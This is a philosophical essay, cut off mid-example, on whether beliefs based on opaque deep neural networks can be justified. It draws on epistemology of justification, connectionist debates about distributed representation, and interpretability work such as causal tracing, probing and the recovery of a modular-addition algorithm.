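# The opacity of deep learning and whether its outputs can be justified

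## What justifies a belief, and what a deep network computes

In deep learning, programmers write a long formula full of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the formula gives mostly right answers. Nobody writes down the rule that turns an input into an answer. The resulting programs, called deep neural networks, read medical scans, predict the shapes of proteins and produce chatbot replies. Anyone who has the file can print every number in such a network. It is far harder to tell from the numbers why the network gave one answer rather than another, which is why people call these networks opaque, or black boxes.

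Opacity raises a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on the outputs of AI systems and, if so, where the justification comes from. Reasons are one familiar source of justification, and people could state their reasons for much of what they believe. If nobody can give the network's reasons, a belief based on its output appears to lack that kind of support. Whether it does depends on what support by reasons requires and on what there is inside a network.

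### Belief by inference

A doctor looks into a feverish child's mouth and finds small white spots inside the cheeks. She knows that these spots, called Koplik's spots, appear in early measles and hardly ever otherwise, so she concludes that the child has measles. Her belief is inferentially justified because other things she knows or justifiably believes support it, and she bases it on them.

*Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a principle on which a person who believes P because of E needs justification both for E and for thinking that E makes P probable. Suppose someone expects Fred to die soon because he has cancer, but she only has a hunch that he has it. She doesn't meet the first requirement. Suppose instead that her evidence is a short "lifeline" on Fred's palm. She can see the line, but she has no reason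 to connect palm lines with length of life, so she doesn't meet the second requirement. She wouldn't meet it even if palm lines did happen to predict death, because she would still have no reason to think so.

Philosophers dispute the second clause. Critics argue that it confuses being justified with being able to show that one is. In their view, the doctor needs good evidence of measles, but she needs a belief about the strength of that evidence only when somebody challenges her. Some defenders weaken the clause to require only that she have some awareness, not necessarily a belief, of the connection between spots and measles.

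Good premises are still not enough, because the doctor might have them and not use them. If she knew about the spots but concluded from a dream that the patient had measles, her belief would be no better justified than if she had only the dream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. Most analyses treat this link as causal, meaning that the reason produces or sustains the belief. But causation alone does not make something a person's reason, as an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga shows. A man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his evidence for the pain. Some philosophers therefore add that the person must take the reason to be a good one.

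Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists four kinds of account of what it is to base a belief on a reason. One of them appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs, and the others do not mention speech. The philosopher Paul Moser, whose causal account the Stanford entry discusses, requires the believer to be aware that the evidence supports the conclusion, but only in the way a person is aware of being cold before thinking "I'm cold". The claim that a belief's grounds must be statable is therefore substantive rather than true by definition.

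Stating the grounds for a belief plainly lets other people use them. If the doctor tells a colleague about the spots, and the colleague knows the rule, she has the same grounds for the same conclusion. Provided she had looked in the child's mouth herself, she could go on believing that the child has measles even if she forgot who had told her about the spots or came to think the doctor a poor diagnostician.

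Not all justification can come from inference, because premises need support too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* illustrates the problem with the belief that a cat is on a mat. If someone cites a second belief to support this one, we can ask what justifies the second, and so on without end. Foundationalists reply that the chain stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as the belief that one has a headache. Their view leaves open the possibility that an opaque network's output could justify a belief in some way other than by supplying premises.

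### Access, and two kinds of grounds

Internalists, in the version of their view that matters most here, hold that whatever justifies a person's belief must be accessible to her on reflection. Another version, mentalism, ties justification to her mental life without requiring that she can inspect all of it. Externalists deny that justification depends only on such internal matters. According to reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. The standard case against externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* takes from Laurence BonJour, concerns a clairvoyant named Norman. Norman's power is completely reliable, but he has no evidence for or against his having it. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President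 is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified. Some externalists reply that it is justified after all. Others would require some internal condition as well as reliability. Still others separate knowledge from justification and point to chicken-sexers, who sort male from female chicks with great success but have no idea how they do it.

The child's father has never heard of Koplik's spots. He believes that his child has measles because the doctor said so and the doctor is usually right. His belief is also inferential, and he can state his premises, but they are grounds about the source, that is, reasons to think that whoever or whatever makes the claim is usually right. The doctor has grounds for the claim, which are reasons that bear on whether the child has measles. People rely on both kinds of grounds in ordinary life. The Stanford entry on foundationalism includes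 a stock example of inference in which someone believes that it will rain next week because of the forecast and the good record of similar forecasts. Those premises are about the forecasts rather than the weather conditions that would bring rain.

Different discoveries can undermine the two kinds of grounds. If the white spots turn out to be milk, the doctor loses her reason for the diagnosis. The father loses his reason for believing it if he learns that she misdiagnosed her last five patients, whether or not the spots are milk. Philosophers call such information a defeater: it removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The father would have trouble noticing a defeater of the first kind, since he does not know that the diagnosis was based on spots.

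### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, which is also a number, and adds up the results. It usually then passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next, until the last layer gives the output. The network's input is also a list of numbers, such as brightness values for a picture or numbers that stand for pieces of words for a sentence.

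The network's parameters are its weights and a constant that each unit may add to its sum. After training, these parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Buijsman and Durán (2024) write in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

Training sets the weights. For each example with a known answer, the procedure measures how far the network's output is from that answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Buijsman and Durán observe that there are too many weights for anyone to follow these adjustments one by one. The finished model also contains no explicit representation of physical quantities. A scientist can point to the term for temperature in a conventional climate model, but a network trained to imitate that model may have no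 such term.

A single unit with two weights can show how training stores facts. The unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs. It has to learn two facts: the input (1, 1) gives 1, and the input (1, −1) gives 3. If the weights are *a* and *b*, the first fact requires *a* + *b* = 1 and the second requires *a* − *b* = 3. Adding the two equations gives 2*a* = 4, so *a* is 2 and *b* is −1.

Training can reach the same numbers without algebra. Both weights start at 0. For each fact, training subtracts the actual output from the right answer to get the error, then adds half the error times each input to that input's weight. On the first fact the error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the second fact the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the error is 3, so the first weight gains 1.5 and the second loses 1.5.

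| Stage | Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first fact | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| After the second fact | 2, −1 | 1 | 3 |
| First weight raised by 1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 4 |

Both facts are spread across the two weights. The weight of 2 is the sum of 0.5 from the first fact and 1.5 from the second, and the split can't be recovered from the total. Nor can we tell from the finished weights which examples the unit was trained on, since training it to give 2 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1) would produce the same pair. Because the facts share weights, a change to one weight alters both answers, as the last row of the table shows. In a distributed representation like this, each item is spread over many weights or units, and each weight or unit helps code many items. Activations can also code several properties at once. When a network stores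 more properties than it has units, along directions that partly overlap, researchers call this superposition.

Distributed storage is only part of the problem. This small unit is easy to describe, since it doubles the first number and subtracts the second. A large network has many units arranged in layers, and it applies a nonlinear function to each sum before passing it on. Without those functions, the layers could be reduced to one simple sum. For most large networks, nobody has found a description that is both complete and short.

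Even the short description, "double the first and subtract the second", explains how the number 3 was produced but gives no reason to think that 3 is the right answer about anything. The doctor's rule connects two things in the world, spots and a disease, while the weights connect numbers with numbers. For the weights to provide grounds for a belief, someone would have to find out what the numbers stand for and why the sum should track the truth.

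### What opacity is

The usual definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", which are roughly the elements that matter for trusting the result. The same program can therefore be less opaque to its designer than to its user, and it may stop being opaque as people learn more about it. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being she is, she could not come to know all those elements. He thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve so many computations, performed so fast, that "no human can examine and justify every element" of them.

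Humphreys allows that what counts as a relevant element varies with the kind of process. One mathematician may count a step as part of a proof's justification where another finds it too trivial to mention. Humphreys also notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what goes on between input and output at all. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, bases an objection on this vagueness. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole simulated climate at a given date, they surely matter, but a scientist can know them because they appear in the output. If they are as small as single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. On either reading, the simulation may not count as opaque.

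Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose proposal Beisbart discusses, repair the notion by calling a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the *justification*. This brings it close to the case of the doctor and her colleague. Beisbart thinks it is still too narrow, because a person might check every step and not understand why the result came out. He prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Adding understanding is important for networks, as a closer look at the file of weights shows.

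Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three levels. The first is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers have patched them over the years with local fixes that keep the model running but have no theoretical basis. The second is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, which takes more than reading the code. For example, two standard cosmology software packages contained integration errors that went unnoticed until a team implemented the same model in both and compared the results. The third is knowledge of a particular run, on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the program would not reveal this. Creel argues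 that a system can be transparent at any one of these levels and opaque at the others.

Creel also sets secrecy aside, and recent releases of model weights let us examine opacity without it. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion parameters of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company released that model's weights in October. Both sets of weights are public, but a person who read one parameter of Kimi K3 per second, day and night, would need almost 89,000 years to read them all.

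Time is only part of the difficulty. Creel imagines an observer who has the weights and the input and traces the response of every neuron through to the final classification. This observer knows in one sense how the code works, but not why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or what a different image would have produced. Textbooks describe the algorithm that guides the learning, but the algorithm the network has learned exists only as a pattern in the weights. Even with a complete trace, the observer lacks transparency at the level of this learned algorithm.

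Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this situation is odd. A physicist's model may fail to match the material object it describes. A neural network is itself mathematics and code, specified exactly, so it has no such gap, and prediction is limited by how well people can understand the network itself. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a network's predictions from that of its learning process, which researchers also do not fully understand. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Ramón Alvarado and Humphreys that some of a network's representations have features that match no familiar concept in language. If so, a person could find the element that decided an output and still have no word for what it represents.

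A complete trace answers one kind of "why?" by giving every cause of the output. But *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) attributes the whole worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions, in which people who ask "why?" want reasons as well as causes. The doctor's colleague asks her for the spots and the rule, not for the billions of causes in her brain.

### The argument to test

With these pieces in place, the case against inferential justification from a network runs as follows.

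1. Inferential justification needs grounds that the believer could state.
2. A network's output comes from its parameters, which no one can state as grounds for the claim.
3. So the user of a network cannot take over its grounds, as the colleague takes over the doctor's.
4. So if the user's belief is justified, something other than the network's own grounds must justify it.

Step 1 is stronger than it needs to be. Moser's unworded awareness would be a counterexample, and a chicken-sexer might be one. But the conclusion still follows from a weaker premise, because the user of a network has no awareness, worded or unworded, that certain weights support the claim on her screen. An externalist may add that she does not need this awareness. That is an objection to the idea that her belief requires such grounds, but it does not show that she has the network's grounds.

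Step 2 is a different sort of claim because it is partly empirical. "No one can" might already be false of some networks, and Humphreys's definition allows it to become false of others because it refers to a particular time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure a trained network carries out from its parameters and activations. Their successes count against step 2 only to the extent that the recovered procedure gives a reason to believe the answer. A provably correct procedure for addition would give such a reason. Discovering that the output depends on the brightness of one corner of the picture would explain the output but discredit it.

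Chatbots may seem to refute step 2 without any research, since they give reasons on request. A user can check those reasons herself, and if they are good, her belief can rest on them. The belief then has ordinary inferential justification, which doesn't depend on the network's weights. Faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons match the process that produced the answer, is a separate question.

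Step 4 still allows the father's approach. A user may reason that the network has been right in most cases of this kind, that it gave this output, and that the output is therefore probably true. She can state both premises and know them without opening the file, so the inference satisfies even the strict version of step 1. Beisbart (2026) considers it fair to rely on a good record in this way. An externalist can go further and drop the requirement that she know the record. Durán (2026) does this in *Beyond Transparency*, holding that the reliability of the algorithmic system is what justifies belief in its output.

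A network's record on cases "of this kind" supports its answer only if the new case is of that kind too. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model. It had scored well on its test cases, but it lost its accuracy when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. A user who asked it about a warmer ocean would have been right about its record and still received a wrong answer. Someone who knows how a method works can often tell where it will stop working, as the doctor knows that her rule is of no use when the patient's mouth is full of milk. The user of an opaque network has to find that limit by testing, and the network's record covers only the cases that somebody thought to test.

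## A small network that stores sixteen propositions

The claim that no one can state a network's parameters as grounds is easiest to examine in a network with very few. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network with 73 parameters and argued that no part of it could be called a belief. Connectionism was then the usual name for the study of neural networks as models of the mind. They concluded that if human memory works like this network, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them, but they left open whether it does. Their reasoning matters for artificial networks either way, because it bears on whether any part of a network can be the premise for an answer.

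### Sixteen sentences and 73 numbers

The network, called Network A, has sixteen input units, one output unit and four "hidden" units between them. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output unit, which makes 64 + 4 = 68 weights. The hidden units and the output unit also each add a constant, for five more parameters.

The network receives each sentence as sixteen digits. The first eight stand for an animal: 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The last eight stand for a property, so "dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. The table gives the property codes and the answers the network had to learn. A dash marks a combination the researchers left out of training.

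| Property | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

Ramsey and colleagues adjusted the parameters by backpropagation, the standard training procedure, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set. They also trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs".

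### Which belief was at work

Common sense treats beliefs as separate items. In one of the paper's examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Common sense also allows one belief to lead to a conclusion without another belief that would support it. In a second example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the assumptions that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose them one at a time,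 that they have a meaning, and that they cause other beliefs and actions.

The basing relation depends on the same assumptions. We can say that the doctor relied on her dream rather than on the white spots only if the dream and her belief about the spots are separate possible causes of her diagnosis.

Older computer models of memory fit the common-sense picture. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the rest, or check which nodes were active during a search. Network A has no such nodes, because its propositions share weights, as the two facts did in the two-weight unit. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role.

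Suppose someone asks why the network accepts "cats have legs". The answer might rest on "dogs have legs", since cats and dogs share so much else, or on "cats have paws". It would be sensible to ask a child who had learned the same sixteen facts which one they relied on, even if the child answered wrongly. If Ramsey and colleagues are right, it is not sensible to ask this about the network, because it has no such premise for the user to adopt. That would be worse than ordinary opacity, where the grounds exist but nobody knows them.

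They compare Network A with Network B, which also stores a sentence about fish eggs. Adding a proposition to a semantic network adds one node, but Network B differs from Network A in many places at once, and no part of the difference corresponds to the added sentence. The two networks also share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that makes both of them store "dogs have fur". The comparison is weaker than it looks because training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on exactly the same sentences would usually end up with different weights too. Some of the difference between A and B may therefore have nothing to do with fish eggs.

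Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no discrete part that represents an individual proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common-sense psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this sort, common-sense psychology is false.

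Only steps 1 and 2 matter to someone who wants to know what an artificial network's output rests on.

### The replies

Ramsey and colleagues borrowed part of their description from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1988 called such networks subsymbolic. A single hidden unit in such a network does not stand for anything we have a word for. Smolensky accepts step 1, and he adds that it may be impossible to attribute a network's failure to any particular state. But he compares networks to quantum mechanics and symbolic models to classical mechanics. Quantum mechanics is more accurate, but nobody concludes from it that planets don't exist. By this comparison, talk of beliefs could survive as a good approximation, and step 4 would not follow. Ramsey and colleagues prefer to compare beliefs to caloric, a fluid that scientists once identified with heat and that turned out not to exist.

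The philosopher Andy Clark looks for beliefs at a higher level than single weights. Stich (1994), reviewing Clark's work in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, interprets him as locating representation in the pattern of activation across the hidden units. The 1990 paper records the four hidden activations that "dogs have fur" produces in Network A as 21, 75, 73 and 12, which we can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. Two networks with very different weights might still group the same sentences together in their respective spaces, which would give them something in common. Clark's reply denies step 1, because it identifies a discrete item for each proposition.

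Ramsey and colleagues had already considered a proposal of this kind. They object that a person believes for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, while an activation pattern exists only as long as the network is processing the sentence. They also reject identifying the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern, because these dispositions cannot act separately. Nothing would count as the disposition for "dogs have legs" contributing to the network's response to "cats have legs" on one occasion but not on another.

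The objection about lasting beliefs is weaker here than it was in 1990, because a user who asks what an answer rests on is asking about one occasion, and activations, unlike weights, differ from one occasion to the next. Network A has a single hidden layer, so it has little room for intermediate conclusions. A network with many layers could have one activation pattern for a premise and another, in a later layer, for the conclusion, and researchers could look for both.

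Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, dispute the move from step 1 to step 2. As they read it, the argument assumes that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network where one can add or delete a single representation.

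We can find separate causal roles by changing something inside the network and seeing which answers change. The sixteen sentences are useful for illustrating this because their codes follow a pattern. Every property of dogs and cats has a code with at least four 1s, and every property of fish has a code with at most three. A person could therefore build a network by hand with only two hidden units. Let *n* be the number of 1s in the property code, and let *f* be the third input digit, which is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. One hidden unit switches on when *n* − 10*f* is at least 4, and the other when 10*f* − *n* is at least 7. The output is "true" if either unit is on. For "dogs have fur", *n* is 4 and *f* is 0, so the first unit switches on. For "fish have legs", the two sums are −6 and 6, so both units stay off. The network gets all seventeen sentences right.

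If the first hidden unit is forced to stay off, the network outputs "false" for every true sentence about dogs or cats but still answers correctly about fish. This intervention separates two causal roles, but they are coarser than propositions, since the first unit handles seven true training sentences together. A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could also object that the example isn't properly distributed, because the two hidden units are discrete parts. The same objection could be raised against any counterexample of this type, because whatever an intervention can separate starts to look like a discrete part.

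Egan's own objection to step 2 does not depend on a special network. Geneticists hold that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. A belief could likewise be a distinct cause even if it is spread over thousands of weights. Step 2 needs a further argument that spread-out representations cause nothing, and Ramsey and colleagues do not give one.

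Egan is right about the logic, so there may be a fact about which stored proposition produced an answer, but a user still needs someone to find it. Ramsey and colleagues concede that the discovery of a hidden discrete coding would seriously undermine their argument, and they leave it to critics to show that one is likely. Whether a network has such a coding is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between networks.

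### Where the opacity comes from

Whether anyone can find such a coding depends partly on what makes networks hard to understand. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five possible causes. Networks are large, continuous (they compute with quantities that vary smoothly) and nonlinear. They are also "instrumental", in that their internal parameters have no defined meaning. Finally, training adjusts these parameters incrementally, after each small batch of examples, in whatever order the batches come.

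Søgaard also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data. Similarly, a doctor may explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

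Søgaard tests each suspected cause of opacity by adding only that property to a model people already find transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. A decision tree is a nested set of if-then rules, and a Naive Bayes classifier combines simple probabilities. Small decision trees are nonlinear and small Naive Bayes models are continuous, so neither property is enough to make a model opaque. Instrumentality isn't enough either, because a tree stays transparent when one of its nodes stands for a compound quantity, such as mass, which is the product of volume and density.

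Søgaard concludes that size, by contrast, is sufficient for inference-opacity, because nobody can follow a tree with a million nested rules. Size is not sufficient for training-opacity, because anyone can work out a given parameter of even an enormous Naive Bayes model from counts in the training data. Incremental training is sufficient for training-opacity if its result depends on the order of the examples. A network with only two parameters can be training-opaque if training adjusted each of them on thousands of examples and nobody recorded the order.

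One might suspect that the five properties are harmful only in combination. Søgaard replies that the literature seems to contain no model that is both small and inference-opaque, and proposes the bold hypothesis that none exists.

Network A is a good test of this hypothesis because it has every property on the list except size. It needs the nonlinearity to separate true sentences from false ones. Together, "dogs have legs" and "fish have scales" contain the same digits as "fish have legs" and "dogs have scales". A single weighted sum would therefore give both pairs the same total, so it could not score the two true sentences high and the two false ones low.

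An expert could still understand Network A. It has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can list the output for each one. Hidden units in small networks can also sometimes be interpreted. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* describes networks with nonmonotonic units, whose activation can fall as well as rise when their input grows, and notes that researchers can often interpret the regularities in them. The table of codes suggests a short rule that might describe what Network A does: it accepts properties whose codes have at least four 1s for dogs and cats, and fewer than four for fish. This rule fits all sixteen training sentences and also gives the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales".

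So the hypothesis survives if inspection can include some patient analysis. It would be better with a measure of "small" that doesn't depend on whether experts can follow the model. Søgaard grants that a long enough chain of simple nonlinear steps would be hard to follow, but attributes this to size. If a model counts as large whenever experts can't follow it, nothing could refute the hypothesis.

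Suppose that Network A does follow the counting rule. Someone could check by giving it a meaningless property code with four 1s and seeing whether it accepts the property for dogs and cats. If it did, we would know that it accepts "cats have legs" because the code for legs contains four 1s, which is no reason to think that cats have legs. The rule works only because the people who assigned the codes gave more 1s to the properties of furry animals. An expert could remove the inference-opacity completely and still find no grounds for the claim.

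We could also look for the premise in the training data by leaving out "dogs have legs", training again and checking whether the new network still accepts "cats have legs". But Søgaard warns that explanations by training data are generally unreliable. Two networks that start from different random weights will respond to different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order. The result might reflect the particular training run more than a dependence between the two facts.

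The contents of a large network can't be listed exhaustively, so people have to work with summaries. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss in performance, but Søgaard points out that this would still leave 50,000 parameters out of a million. A summary short enough to grasp has to leave things out, and shorter summaries tend to be less faithful to the original network.

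### Single facts in a language model

Researchers have tried to find individual propositions in networks vastly larger than Network A. In the best-known attempt, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) searched a language model called GPT-J for the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes their method, causal tracing. Meng's team first gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They restored the original activations in different layers and checked which restorations brought "Paris" back. Restoring the last layer before the output had the largest effect, as expected, followed by restoring certain activations in a middle layer.

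Researchers can then retrain the middle layer so that the model produces "Rome" instead. The edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome for people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. This resembles changing a single belief, which was supposed to be impossible in a distributed network. But the change is patchy, because the edited model does not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who believed the new story would. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already proposed a suitable standard: a change to one belief should carry over to the beliefs it entails and leave unrelated ones alone.

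In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found the more basic problem that causal tracing results did not predict which layer would be best to edit. They could override a stored fact by editing weights in layers other than the one tracing had picked out. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better. Edits may work in other layers because a later layer can write "Rome" over whatever the earlier layers supply, without any change to the place where the fact is stored.

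A more recent paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), addresses the reverse question. The findings of Hase and colleagues imply that editing alone provides weak evidence, because if edits in several layers can all change the answer, success in one layer hardly shows that the fact was stored there.

Step 2 of the argument against beliefs still fails. Causal tracing shows that particular activations helped to produce "Paris" on a particular run, whatever the weights may be doing. The method is of limited use to someone who wants grounds for the answer, but for a different reason. Meng's team were looking for the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is the answer itself, and finding where a model stores an answer doesn't supply a premise that supports it.

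### Reading propositions off the machine

A user who wanted premises would need a record of how one state led to another. Chalmers proposes something close to this, which he calls *thought logging*. A thought-logging system would take a full specification of what a network computes and list the network's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extension called *reason logging* would link earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped form. With a complete reason log, a user could see whether a machine in Clouseau's position had relied on the hotel or the train, and could then check the hotel.

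Some critics doubt that there is anything to log. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it misleading to say that a bare language model has beliefs. Such a model only turns text into probabilities for what comes next, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points to a mismatch between discrete propositions and the continuous vectors that language models compute with. Chalmers avoids much of this criticism by defining attitudes broadly enough that they don't require a mind. In his sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. He also thinks that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, though he refers readers to Ramsey and colleagues for the opposing view.

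The best evidence on Chalmers's side comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input, and these could tell whether a given square held a black piece. The activations might only have happened to correlate with the board, so the researchers also changed the pattern for a black piece on a square into the pattern for a white one, and the network made moves that suited a white piece. People can therefore identify a single proposition in the activations and alter it, with the right effect on what the network does. This counts against step 1 as well as step 2, at least for activations.

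Othello is an easy case, though, because the researchers always knew where the pieces were. A probe needs training examples for which someone already knows whether the proposition is true, and it covers only that proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame this in 2024 by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. This let them extract facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". Other methods extract features without a prepared list, but they find concepts more readily than whole propositions. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades.

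Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, questions whether the internal parts of a network correspond to parts of the world. Researchers often say that a pattern of activation "represents" something when they mean that it has a certain function inside the network. This differs from corresponding to part of the world, as a term in a simple statistical model may correspond to a person's height. Input and output units do correspond to things in the world, because people assign them to measured quantities. But Duede argues that the available evidence doesn't justify a general belief that the units and weights in between represent individual aspects of the world.

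One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy is absorbed or released when a material forms from its elements. Its developers noticed that activations in the first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and took this as a sign that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede thinks that such interpretations assume the correspondence they are supposed to establish. Distributed storage is another reason for doubt, because adding one training example, or just running the training again, changes what units throughout the network contribute. There is therefore little reason to expect any single unit to acquire a stable meaning.

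The Othello experiment partly answers this by using intervention to tie a pattern of activation to a particular square. The pattern can span many units, so individual units don't need to mean anything. But Duede denies only that we can assume such a correspondence in general, and a result from one board game doesn't show that we can. Chemists would most like to use a network to find regularities they don't yet know, but a probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has those for undiscovered regularities.

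## An arithmetic network whose method was fully recovered

Arithmetic is useful for studying the procedures inside networks because people already know the right answers and several ways to reach them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add and then worked out from its weights how it adds. The network has about 226,000 parameters, compared with 73 in Network A, so nobody could have found the method just by reading the weights.

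### Adding on a clock

The network performs modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2. The network's numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 becomes 0. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. At first it only memorised those sums and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

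According to the team, the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. This is how the method would work for 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, where one hour is an angle *w* of 30 degrees:

1. Turn each number into an angle and record the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 9 becomes 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry: cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2 o'clock.
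3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which equals cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*. For *c* = 2 this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or 1 after allowing for rounding. For *c* = 3, whose angle has cosine 0 and sine 1, it is about 0.87.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

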